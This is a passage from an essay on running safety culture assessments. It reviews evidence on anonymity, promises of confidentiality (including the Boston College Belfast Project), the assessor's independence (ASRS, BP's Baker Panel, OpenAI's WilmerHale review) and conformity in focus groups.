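Soldiers are closer to employees than students are, because their superiors control their careers. Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, surveyed 611 British service personnel in Iraq in early 2009. The researchers alternately handed out an anonymous form and one that asked for name, service number and home address, with a promise that commanders would never see the answers. Probable post-traumatic stress disorder appeared in 4.8% of the anonymous forms (15 people) and 1.7% of the identifiable ones (five people). Reports of more common mental disorders differed by less, 22.9% against 18.1%,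 and chance could explain that difference.

The form also asked about superiors. Anonymity doubled the share who agreed that leaders discourage the use of mental health services, from 4.6% to 9.3%. It barely affected agreement with "my leaders would blame me", which went from 23.5% to 25.3%. Fear and colleagues tested eleven such statements without adjusting for the number of tests, so the doubling could be partly due to chance. Sixteen people left out their sex on the anonymous form, while nobody did on the other form. They may simply have skipped the question, but in a force that was about nine-tenths male, a woman who answered it would have been much easier to identify.

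A more careful trial found no clear benefit from privacy. For *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (2014), Murdoch, Simon and colleagues posted questionnaires about combat, sexual assault and other traumas to 324 men who had served during the 1990–91 Gulf War and later applied for disability benefits. They randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy. The least private questionnaire had an identifying code on its front page. In the intermediate version, the code was on the return envelope, which staff separated from the questionnaire on arrival. The most private version came back in an unmarked envelope, and the veteran posted a separate card to show that he had replied.

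Reports of sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3% and were highest in the group with the intermediate level of privacy. If privacy produced candor, they should have risen with each increase in privacy. Response rates did not differ significantly by privacy, though paying $20 instead of $10 raised them from 52.8% to 68.1%. Each privacy group returned fewer than 70 questionnaires, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

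Murdoch and colleagues suggest that privacy may change who replies, rather than how honestly they reply. An anonymous survey might yield more reports of abuse because abused people are more willing to fill it in. Similarly, an anonymous workplace form may attract people with a grievance while contented staff throw it away. An assessor who receives more complaints through an anonymous channel therefore can't assume that fear explains the difference.

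To compare the men who replied with those who didn't, the researchers marked each questionnaire with a sticker that carried a coarse code for age group, branch of service and benefits. Hundreds of thousands of veterans could share one code, but among 400 employees the same code might fit only two people. They also disguised the sticker as part of a return address. An employee who spotted something like that on an "anonymous" form would reasonably conclude that the assessor had lied.

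Anonymity can also make answers less accurate. In the three studies of college students in *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports* (Lelkes and colleagues, 2012), complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate, and they put less effort into answering. The researchers' explanation is that people who can't be held to account have less reason to lie but also less reason to take care. This doesn't contradict Ong and Weiss, since a student knows without much thought whether he cheated. An employee needs to make an effort to remember how often her crew skipped a check last year, and an interviewer can encourage that effort.

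The student and military studies used written questionnaires, so their findings on anonymity apply only loosely to face-to-face conversations. It makes sense for most assessors to ask how common a practice is on an anonymous form and use confidential interviews to find out how it works and why it persists.

### The Belfast Project

A promise can encourage employees to speak even if the assessor cannot keep it. Boston College, in Massachusetts, made a promise it could not keep. In 2001 it began recording interviews with former members of the paramilitary groups that fought in the Troubles, the conflict that began in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people on the republican side. By 2006 the archive also held interviews with 14 members of Protestant paramilitary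 groups and one member of law enforcement.

The project took far stricter precautions than a typical safety culture assessment does. According to *In re* (2012), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, it replaced interviewees' names with codes, and only Moloney and the librarian could see the key. Participants had to agree not to reveal that the project existed. The leaders stored the recordings in a restricted room of the university library and decided against keeping copies in Belfast.

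The weak point was the wording of the contracts. Before the project started, the librarian told Moloney that he had not yet consulted a lawyer and could not guarantee that the university would be able to refuse a court order. Moloney's contract therefore required him to guarantee interviewees their conditions "to the extent American law allows". But the agreement that interviewees signed, which restricted access until after their deaths and gave each of them "the ultimate power of release", did not mention this limit on their protection.

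In 2010 Moloney published a book and released a documentary based on interviews with two participants who had died, as their agreements allowed. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, a former IRA member who was still alive, had given an interview and admitted a part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and killed in 1972. In 2011 the US government, at the request of the British authorities, served the university with subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. The first covered Price and one of the dead participants. The next covered anything about McConville in 176 interviews with the 24 other republicans.

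The university went to court but lost most of its argument, and a district judge who had read the material ordered the release of 85 interviews. On appeal, the First Circuit found in *In re* (2013) that several of these had nothing to do with McConville. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, that left 11 to hand over. The court based this reduction on relevance, having already held in 2012 that breaking a researcher's promise of confidentiality is not by itself an injury under the First Amendment or the common law.

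The tapes then turned out to be poor evidence. Prosecutors charged Ivor Bell, an elderly republican, with soliciting McConville's murder, and relied on recordings they said were of him. In Belfast Crown Court's *R v Ivor Bell* (2019), Mr Justice O'Hara refused to admit them. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reports that he considered McIntyre a biased interviewer who was "out to get" the Sinn Féin politician Gerry Adams. The judge accepted that a false promise of confidentiality might have "liberated" Bell to tell the truth, but thought it might equally have left him free to lie. The Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell* records that the jury acquitted him after prosecutors offered no further evidence. He had already been found unfit for an ordinary criminal trial.

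McIntyre had also recorded his own memories for the archive. Detectives wanted the recordings for an investigation that included a 1976 bombing in Belfast, and in 2018 he began a legal challenge to keep the police from hearing them. ITV's *Anthony McIntyre Boston College interviews on IRA activity to be handed over* (2024) reports that the challenge failed.

Prosecutors rarely want a safety culture assessor's notes, but a fatal accident can change that. If a valve fails and kills someone in June, notes from April in which a technician admits signing for checks that nobody did become evidence in a criminal case and probably several lawsuits. An assessor who wants to make an honest promise of confidentiality should take legal advice before the first interview and put any limits in the document the employee sees. The limit might read, "I won't tell anyone who you are unless a court orders me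 to." Columbia University's oral history researchers apparently give a similar warning. It may discourage some employees from speaking, but those who do will know the risk.

### When the danger can't wait

An assessor sometimes has to break confidentiality even without a court order. For example, an employee may reveal that a relief valve on a boiler in service is jammed shut. EFCOG requires the team to report imminent danger immediately, which is clearly right in this case, whatever the assessor promised.

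The assessor can often report the hazard without naming the source, by telling the site to inspect that valve today. If only two people knew about the problem, this would reveal that one of them reported it. Asking the site to inspect every valve on the line would hide the source better but take some extra work. If she can do it immediately, the employee may prefer to report the valve herself and get the credit.

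Deciding what counts as imminent is harder. Eleven unchecked valves might be harmless or hours from failing, and the interviewer may lack the engineering knowledge to tell. If the team leaves the threshold vague, each interviewer will have to set it alone, after promising confidentiality. It is better for the team to agree on the threshold beforehand, choose an engineer whom interviewers can consult without naming employees, and tell every employee about the exception before the first question.

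### Promises backed by law

Legislatures and courts can give investigators the protection that Boston College lacked. After a serious crash, the US military runs a safety investigation separately from the legal one. Safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military will use their statements only to prevent accidents, not to discipline them. An Air Force pilot who was badly injured when he ejected from his aircraft sued companies over the ejection equipment, and the companies used freedom of information law to request what witnesses had told the safety investigators. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Air Force could withhold the confidential statements.

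England has a similar arrangement for healthcare, which its supporters call a "safe space". The Health and Care Act 2022 established the Health Services Safety Investigations Body to investigate harm to patients without assigning blame. Its investigators can require people to give them information, and the Act generally forbids them to disclose it. Investigators may disclose it to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, and the High Court can order disclosure if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations and to the safety of care.

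Critics, including the patients' charity Action against Medical Accidents, object that this secrecy can shield wrongdoers and deny families answers. For example, a nurse might tell investigators that a colleague ignored an alarm for twenty minutes before a patient died. If the published report only recommends better alarms, the patient's family may never learn what the colleague did, and the colleague may keep working.

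Defenders reply that without the protection, the nurse might not have mentioned the alarm, and the family would have been no better informed and the next patient no safer. The protection also covers only what people tell the investigators, not the underlying facts. The family can still get the medical records and question witnesses at an inquest, and the police and professional regulators can collect their own evidence.

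This reply depends on the quality of those other inquiries. If they are thorough, the protected interview adds knowledge that nobody would otherwise have had, and the family loses little. But the hospital's staff may have told the truth only to the one body that can't pass it on if the other inquiries are slow or weak. Nobody knows how many witnesses would have stayed silent without the law, and experiments with student questionnaires can't settle that.

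An assessor working for a private company usually has no such law to rely on. The company can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for what they reveal, but the promise doesn't bind a regulator or a prosecutor. Some companies have their lawyers conduct the interviews so that attorney–client privilege will cover them. In the United States, however, that privilege ordinarily belongs to the company, not the employee. If the company later decides to cooperate with prosecutors, it can give them the technician's statement about the two signatures without asking her.

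## Independence of the assessor

Every assessor answers to somebody, just as a company's lawyers answer to the company. Employees try to work out who the assessor answers to before they decide how much to say.

Independence has several parts, and an assessor can have some of them without the others.

| Part | What can go wrong if management controls it |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the assessor | Management picks a firm known for mild reports |
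| Who pays | Management cuts the budget when the findings become awkward |
| Who picks the interviewees | The frankest employees never get an invitation |
| Who sees the notes | Managers read what their own staff said about them |
| Who controls publication | Management delays, trims or buries the report |
| Whether the assessor hopes for more work | The assessor softens the findings without anyone asking |

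A company can pay for an assessment without controlling it. ONR recovers most of its costs from the nuclear companies it regulates, but a company can't withhold the money or choose its inspector. Companies do have some influence over the questions. Shaw explains that inspectors normally add themes that a company's leaders ask about, if they fit the study's aims. A consultant paid a fixed fee in advance has less reason to worry that the client will withhold payment, but may still go easy on the client in the hope of another contract. Evaluators such as METR, which assess AI companies' models and safeguards, need the companies' permission to return even if they charge nothing.

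The best evidence that appointment and pay matter comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat were required to have their emissions measured by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues put a random selection of factories under different rules. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the old rules often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new rules they reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered most. It also tested only the auditors' honesty, whereas in safety culture interviews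 the employees' answers may also depend on who is asking.

### What employees believe about the assessor

Employees seldom see an assessor's contract, so they judge the assessor's independence by what they have seen and heard. They can mistake an assessor who is not independent for one who is, or the reverse.

An outside company ran Open Talk, a hotline that let employees at BP's US refineries raise concerns anonymously. After a 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, examined how people used the hotline. The five refineries had more than 10,000 employees and contractors, but Open Talk received only two reports from them about process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks, as opposed to slips and falls) in 2005 and four in the first nine months of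 2006. Most of the hourly workers the panel's staff interviewed had never heard of the hotline. Others said they would never use it because they doubted it was anonymous. Making the hotline more independent would not have helped with either problem.

The technician with the unchecked valves would talk if she thought her chance of being identified was below 7.5%. She would stay silent if she thought it was 25%, even if the assessor guarded its notes so well that the real chance was 2%. She would talk to an assessor that routinely showed its notes to her manager if she thought the chance was 5%, and her manager would find out. The second assessor would get better testimony, at least until staff learned that it shared its notes.

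Small signs influence whether employees believe the assessor is independent. An invitation from the site manager's email address suggests that the site manager is in charge, and so does an escort to the interview room, as at Hanford. An assessor can find out what employees believe by asking early on, "Who do you think I work for, and who do you think will read this?" Mistaken answers are often easy to correct. If the answers are accurate and reveal a real problem, the assessor should change the arrangement.

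### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. As *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommended that the FAA set up a system for reporting unsafe conditions. The FAA started its own programme in April 1975.

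The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, and now it was asking them to report their own mistakes. According to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, the FAA quickly recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting a programme it ran. It asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power over pilots, to run the programme instead. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* adds that NASA also wanted the reports for its own research on human error. NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened on 15 April 1976, and the FAA agreed to fund it.

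Pilots probably distrusted the FAA, but the accounts that people often cite as proof show only that the FAA expected this distrust, not that anyone had measured it.

A report goes through the system as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an incident online or on a paper form. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* mentions postage-free copies in places such as crew rooms. Part of the form, the identification strip, carries the reporter's name and contact details.
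2. Analysts read the report and can telephone the reporter if something is unclear.
3. Staff stamp the identification strip with the date and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy.
4. They remove other details that could identify anyone, then enter the account in a database that the public can search.
5. If the FAA learns of the incident some other way and takes action, the reporter can produce the strip as proof of having filed. The FAA can still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the report meets its conditions.

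The conditions include that the reporter filed within ten days of the incident and that the violation was inadvertent. The FAA may not ask NASA for information that could reveal anyone's identity, and NASA may not release it to the FAA. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

Reports rose from about 3,000 a year at the start to 32,000 by 1997. AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) puts the total at more than 474,000 by the system's thirtieth anniversary, and NASA now puts it at over two million. Officials told AIN that nobody had ever breached a reporter's anonymity. AIN also reports that trade groups had recently helped prevent a funding cut that could have closed the system. The organisation that funds the system can't see reporters' names, but whoever controls the budget could still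 end the programme.

These figures show that a regulator can get people to report their own mistakes through a third party, but not how much the third party's independence contributes, because the system, which NASA describes as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent by design, had all four features from the start. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace also has a strong reason to file within ten days whether or not she trusts NASA, because the strip proving that she filed may save her licence.

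Independence also doesn't explain most of the growth in reports, since NASA was just as independent in years with 3,000 reports as in years with 32,000. Pilots may have needed time to hear about the system and see that it kept its promises. Many US airlines now also run their own schemes, in which a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. Pilots file large numbers of these reports even though the regulator is on the committee, which suggests that credible protection from punishment can make up for much of the missing independence.

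ASRS also differs from a culture assessment in that pilots report single events, usually their own errors. An employee who tells an assessor that her manager puts the schedule before safety needs protection from that manager, which a federal waiver of penalties would not provide.

### The Baker Panel at BP

The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency investigating the Texas City explosion, urged BP to commission an independent panel on its safety culture. Formally, the panel was only partly independent. BP's chief executive appointed the members and judged whether any of them had a conflict of interest, and BP paid for everything. But only the panel could remove a member, and it hired its own staff. BP could comment on the report and request factual corrections, but the panel alone decided the final content.

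The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people in 2006. It also held a public meeting near each refinery and ran an anonymous survey, but it did not list focus groups among its methods.

About half of the interviewees at the refineries were hourly workers, 324 from BP and 36 from contractors. The panel's staff chose the BP workers from lists that BP and the union compiled jointly at four refineries. At the fifth, Cherry Point in Washington State, the workers had no union and BP compiled the list alone. Neither BP nor the union could have a lawyer or anyone else in the room. The interviewers did not put the workers under oath or make transcripts. They explained that they did not represent BP, the union or the worker, and that they would not share the substance of the interview with BP. They promised to do everything in their power to protect confidentiality but said they could not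 guarantee it, a more honest promise than Boston College's.

BP controlled the list at Cherry Point, which had the best safety culture of the five refineries according to the interviews. The survey results make it unlikely that BP achieved this simply by sending its happiest workers. Seventy-four per cent of the workforce there answered the survey, and only 1% of operators disagreed that the refinery's culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 23% at Texas City and 30% at Toledo, in Ohio.

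The rules for managers were different. BP lawyers attended the interviews with corporate managers, each refinery's senior leaders, and any other manager who wanted a lawyer there. The panel thought that managers were generally candid, but nobody can check this judgement without transcripts. In the survey, 22% of operations managers at Texas City and 24% at Toledo indicated that they could not challenge refinery management's decisions on process safety without fear of negative consequences. People with that fear may not have spoken freely in front of the company's lawyer. Even so, many managers at Texas City acknowledged that production had effectively come before process safety in the past.

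Much of what the workers told the panel was already in BP's files. A consultant had reported in 2004 that people at Toledo consistently said that cost and production overrode safety. Another finished a study of the culture at Texas City in January 2005, two months before the explosion. The site's business plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months." Assessors hired by BP had therefore heard candid testimony, but the refinery's attempts to act on it had been largely ineffective.

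The panel also compared all five refineries and found that serious weaknesses were not confined to Texas City. It traced the problem up to executives who had taken falling injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe from explosions. An assessor hired by a refinery manager would have found it hard to investigate those executives, and harder to publish the findings. In this case, the panel's independence seems to have mattered more for what happened to workers' testimony afterwards than for getting them to talk.

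In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, Merritt praised the panel's work as thorough, independent and credible. Her agency had proposed the panel, so it was not a neutral judge.

### When the company's lawyers ask the questions

After a scandal or accident, companies often have lawyers interview employees. The lawyers may come from an outside firm with no other ties to the company, but the company is still their client. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a drug company could refuse to give the tax authorities what its employees had told its lawyers in an internal investigation.

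Because the privilege belongs to the company, lawyers in the United States usually begin with an "Upjohn warning". The lawyer would tell the technician that he represents the company, not her, and that only the company can waive the privilege covering their conversation. He would also ask her to keep the conversation confidential, but she could still report the missing valve checks themselves to a regulator.

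A formal warning that the employer may disclose what an interviewee says is fair to her, and she would be wise to take it seriously, but it is a poor way to start a frank conversation about culture. Singer, Hippler and Schwarz found that elaborate promises of confidentiality make people wary, and such a warning probably makes them even more so.

Lawyers do have advantages over other assessors. Employers can usually require employees to cooperate, so lawyers can reach people who would decline a voluntary interview. They can show emails to a witness who claims not to remember. The company may also let them investigate more thoroughly because the results are privileged. These strengths suit an inquiry into who did what on a particular day. They are less useful for finding out what people have stopped noticing, because a witness who has just heard a legal warning tends to answer only the question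 asked.

OpenAI used this kind of review after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The company then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the agreement that brought Altman back, oversaw the work.

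When the review ended in March 2024, OpenAI published a short summary. WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

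OpenAI did not publish a full report, any testimony, or a breakdown of how many interviewees were ordinary employees. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later complained in *The Economist* that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not released the report even to its employees.

The review was partly independent, because an outside firm, WilmerHale, conducted it and Altman did not oversee it. But OpenAI was the client and decided what to publish, and Altman was already running the company again while the lawyers interviewed people who worked for him. An executive who had criticised him to the old board had good reason to be careful about repeating the criticism. This doesn't establish that anyone held back, and WilmerHale may have heard a great deal that the summary leaves out, but outsiders can't test the conclusion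 without the testimony. The finding about safety is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI's staff felt able to raise safety concerns, because the review investigated why the board had acted.

### Insiders, outsiders and mixed teams

An assessor from inside the organisation knows the work and can notice an evasion. If the technician says that the valve checks "sometimes get squeezed", an outsider may write this down without following it up. An insider who has done the job knows that each check takes 40 minutes, so eleven take more than seven hours. If the sign-off sheet shows all eleven in one afternoon, the insider can ask how the crew managed it.

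Insiders may also have stopped noticing a problem. At BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana, operators openly recorded higher pressure than intended at seven of eight safety devices on one tower in their quarterly logs, every quarter for two years. Outside consultants to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel read the logs during a visit in March 2006 and immediately told the refinery's management. BP quickly fixed the problem.

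The National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, which advises the offshore oil and gas industry, suggests that employees sometimes trust external organisations more and so answer more candidly. But it advises the company to keep ownership of the assessment, because employees who think management has outsourced the problem may conclude that it isn't serious. For the technician, an outsider can reduce both her fear of being identified and her hope that anyone will act.

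Research on survey interviewers supports part of the case for outside assessors. *Underreporting of Substance Use in a National Longitudinal Youth Cohort* (Mensch and Kandel, 1988) examined a survey in which interviewers visited young Americans year after year. The more often respondents had met their interviewer, the less drug use they reported. Mensch and Kandel suggested that people are more guarded with someone they expect to see again. Employees may well see an internal assessor again, perhaps as their next supervisor.

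Strangers don't always make better interviewers. In *The Limitations of Stranger-Interviewers in Rural Kenya* (2006), Weinreb compared local interviewers with outsiders and concluded that the local ones collected better data. Villagers had reasons to be suspicious of strangers asking questions. Workers who have seen several teams of consultants arrive just before redundancies may be similarly suspicious of an outside assessor.

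Having something in common with the interviewer can also encourage people to say what makes them look good. In *The Effects of Race of the Interviewer on Measures of Electoral Participation by Blacks* (1988), Anderson, Silver and Abramson used official records to check Americans' claims that they had voted. Black non-voters in mainly Black neighbourhoods were more likely to claim falsely that they had voted if the interviewer was also Black, probably because they expected a Black interviewer to care more about whether they voted. By the same logic, a technician might complain about management more freely to a fellow technician but find it harder to tell him that she signed for checks she hadn't done.

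None of these studies was about safety at work, and they don't establish a rule about who should ask the questions. A team running a large assessment could test whether the interviewer matters by randomly assigning employees to inside or outside interviewers and comparing what the two groups report. The Baker Panel's staff interviewed 360 hourly workers, which would have allowed 180 in each group, enough to detect a big difference, but 16 interviews would be far too few to show much.

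Most assessors can get some of both advantages from a mixed team. EFCOG's usual arrangement, an internal leader with at least one outside member, adds an outside perspective but leaves an insider in charge of the notes. The Baker Panel instead recruited people who knew similar work but weren't on BP's staff. One member had spent more than twenty years at the neighbouring Texas City chemical plant before becoming a union safety official, and another had been a refining executive at ConocoPhillips. Bowman (2007) told Congress in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman* that he was chosen for his experience with the nuclear navy.

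A smaller assessor can do something similar by hiring a retired technician, or borrowing one from another company, to interview alongside an outside specialist. The site's own experts can explain the equipment and help write the questions beforehand, without attending the interviews or reading the notes. The borrowed technician may know an employee's manager, especially in a small industry, so the team should show employees the interviewers' names in advance and let them ask for someone else. Management can still take responsibility for the response by committing, before the interviews start, to answer every finding in writing by a fixed date, while leaving the outsiders to decide what the findings are.

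## Rank and conformity in focus groups

Even employees who fully trust the assessor may hold back in front of each other. In a private interview, the technician who signed for two valve checks that nobody had done has only the assessor to worry about. In a focus group, five or more colleagues also hear her, and their presence can keep her quiet in three ways.

If a technician's foreman attends her focus group, she may defer to him because he influences her pay and her next assignment. If everyone there is a technician, she may still conform, going along with the others because she doubts her own judgement or doesn't want to stand out. She may also stay quiet because of pluralistic ignorance, in which the members of a group misjudge what the others think. Suppose all six technicians in a group worry about skipped checks, but nobody mentions them. Each takes the others' silence to mean that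 they are content, and concludes that only she is worried.

Sending the foreman out of the room removes deference but not conformity or pluralistic ignorance. People conform less when somebody else dissents or when they can answer privately. Pluralistic ignorance is a factual mistake about what others in the group think, so an assessor may be able to end it by telling the group how many of its members share a worry.

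Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, gives an early example from a survey by the psychologist Daniel Katz. Most of the white fraternity members Katz studied said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they consistently voted against it because they thought most of the others objected. Company directors seem to make the same kind of mistake. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, argue that outside directors, who don't work for the company, underestimate how much their fellow directors share their concerns. They surveyed outside directors of more than 200 companies, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to keep their doubts to themselves if no other director expressed any.

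Some shared silences have other causes. Most of the silent employees in Milliken and colleagues' study already believed their colleagues were just as uncomfortable, so they would have learned little from a show of hands.

### Asch's experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch measured conformity among equals in the 1950s. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes how he seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and showed them two cards, one with a single line and the other with three. The students called out in turn which of the three lines was as long as the single line. The task was easy because the wrong lines were off by at least three-quarters of an inch. But all except one of the students were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds those students unanimously gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard almost everyone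 else answer before he did.

People who judge the lines from Asch's conformity experiments without any pressure get fewer than 1% wrong. When the majority answered wrongly, Asch's 123 subjects gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time. The British Psychological Society points out that textbooks tend to neglect how often subjects resisted. Subjects defied the majority in the other 63.2% of their answers, a quarter of them never gave in, and only 5% always did.

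Asch then varied the conditions:

| Condition | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| An ally who answers correctly | About a quarter of the usual rate |
| A dissenter who is even more wrong than the majority | 9% |
| Subject writes his answer instead of saying it | 12.5% |

Three opponents produced nearly the full effect, so an assessor gains little by cutting a group from eight people to six. Having an ally made much more difference than the number of opponents. Even a dissenter whose answers were worse than the majority's freed most subjects to answer correctly. In a focus group, someone who exaggerates wildly ("they'd let this place burn down to make a deadline") may similarly make it easier for a colleague to offer a milder, more accurate criticism.

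People can also start conforming when an ally joins the majority. In one version of the experiment, a partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. He then joined the majority, and the subjects began making mistakes about as often as if they had never had an ally. Their errors rose less when the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean.

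In the written version, 14 students each arrived "late" and, on that pretext, wrote down their answers while the others called theirs out. The sample was small, and the answers were not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's.

When Asch interviewed his subjects, some of those who had given in said they had quickly decided that the others were right. Others had suspected the majority of merely following the first speaker, but went along anyway. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, which is about how to measure these two responses separately, calls a change of mind "acceptance" and a change only in what people say "compliance". The difference matters to assessors because a technician who only complied with the group can still give her real opinion in private.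 If the group has persuaded her that nothing is wrong, a private interview won't recover her original opinion.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern, with five accomplices for each real subject and 202 usable results. When the accomplices gave wrong answers, unpaid students did too 33% of the time, compared with 25% for students paid one Swiss franc per correct answer.

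The students also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics after hearing the accomplices answer. When the accomplices agreed that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed too, compared with 29% when the accomplices disagreed. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap is between two groups under opposite pressures, so it isn't the share of students who abandoned their opinions. Because nobody answered the questions alone, the experiment can't show how far either group moved from its members' real opinions.

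### How criticising an employer differs from judging lines

A group may influence employees more than it influenced Asch's students, who could see the right answer. Whether management really puts safety first is a matter of judgement, and people who are unsure have more reason to rely on others. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) in which some participants could win $20 for accuracy. The prize reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard, which may be because people who badly want to get a difficult question right look to the group for help.

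The students also risked only slight embarrassment in front of strangers, whereas employees have to work with the other participants afterward. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication in which students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Franzen and Mader leave open whether dissent is harder or easier among friends.

In other ways, employees are in a stronger position than Asch's subjects. Asch scripted his majority to be unanimous, while a real group often includes at least one other person with doubts. The technician can explain herself, and she was there when the crew skipped the checks, which the others may not know about. She can also say nothing, which Asch's subjects could not. Conformity in a focus group is therefore more likely to appear as silence or vagueness than as a false statement.

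Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, came closer to a focus group by having people discuss a local political issue face to face. Franzen and Mader report that 38% changed their opinion after 30 to 45 minutes of discussion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted their opinion. The experiment had only 58 participants, and some may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument rather than to conform.

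The 36.8% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many answers in a focus group are untrue. The experiments are more useful for choosing precautions, because having an ally and answering in writing each reduced errors a great deal, even when the pressure was entirely artificial.

### Groups compared with single interviews

If colleagues inhibit each other, people should say more when they are alone with an interviewer. Two studies that tested this reached opposite results.

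Kaplowitz (2000), in *Statistical analysis of sensitive topics in group and individual interviews*, studied 97 people who lived around a lagoon in Yucatán, Mexico. They discussed their shared mangrove swamps in either 12 focus groups or 19 individual interviews, all with the same professional moderator and list of topics. Socially sensitive subjects were 18 times more likely to come up in the interviews than in the focus groups.

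In *Comparing focus groups and individual interviews*, Guest and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to a focus group or an individual interview and asked them all the same questions about health care. They counted how often men volunteered something personal that was taboo, illegal or stigmatised. According to *Learning about focus groups from an RCT*, a post from FHI 360, the institute where some of the researchers worked, all ten kinds of disclosure were more common in the focus groups, and the difference was statistically significant for four.

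| | Kaplowitz | Guest and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 12 | 40, with 310 men |
| Interviews | 19 | 40 |
| Subject | A shared lagoon | Health and health care |
| More sensitive material in | Interviews | Groups |

Much of the contradiction arises because Guest and colleagues counted the sessions in which a topic came up rather than the men who raised it. Mental illness came up in 15 of the 40 groups and six of the 40 interviews, but a group contained nearly eight men on average, and any of them could raise it. If each man in a group had independently had the same 15% chance of raising it as a man interviewed alone, it would have come up in about 29 groups. The actual figure of 15 is what one would expect if each man's chance had been only about 6%.

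The men may therefore have been less forthcoming in groups, even though each group as a whole revealed more. The 6% is only rough, because the count would miss any disclosure prompted by another man's in the same group. Each man also had far less time to talk in a group, so he may have kept quiet because he had no chance to speak, rather than because the others made him uncomfortable.

This can't explain the result in Yucatán, where a whole group was less likely to raise a sensitive subject than a single person was. The kind of secret probably matters. The men in Durham were describing their own lives, and someone who admits to depression accuses no one else in the room. People who share a lagoon probably know each other, and a frank remark about how somebody uses it may well offend a neighbour. The interviewer may matter too. A white woman conducted all the Durham sessions, and FHI 360 notes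 that black men may have reacted to her differently in a group.

Most testimony about safety culture resembles the lagoon case more than the health discussion, because it concerns things colleagues did that everyone has to live with. The technician might find it easier to admit in a group that she is exhausted, especially if someone else has just done so, than to say that her crew falsifies records.

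A later experiment, also in North Carolina, supports this distinction between disclosing something personal and disagreeing with others. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* compared 24 focus groups in which women discussed pregnancy and the Zika virus. Six groups met in person, six by video, six in a typed chat and six on a message board. Personal disclosures did not differ significantly between the formats. But on a question about abortion, at least one woman disagreed with the others in five of the chat groups, five of the message board groups, three of the video groups and one of the in-person groups. The researchers made many comparisons, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. One participant explained that seeing the others on video had made her more nervous about being open.

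A typed discussion might help a safety assessor for the same reason, but it also creates a written record of who said what. Employees who type on company laptops may reasonably worry about who can read that record.

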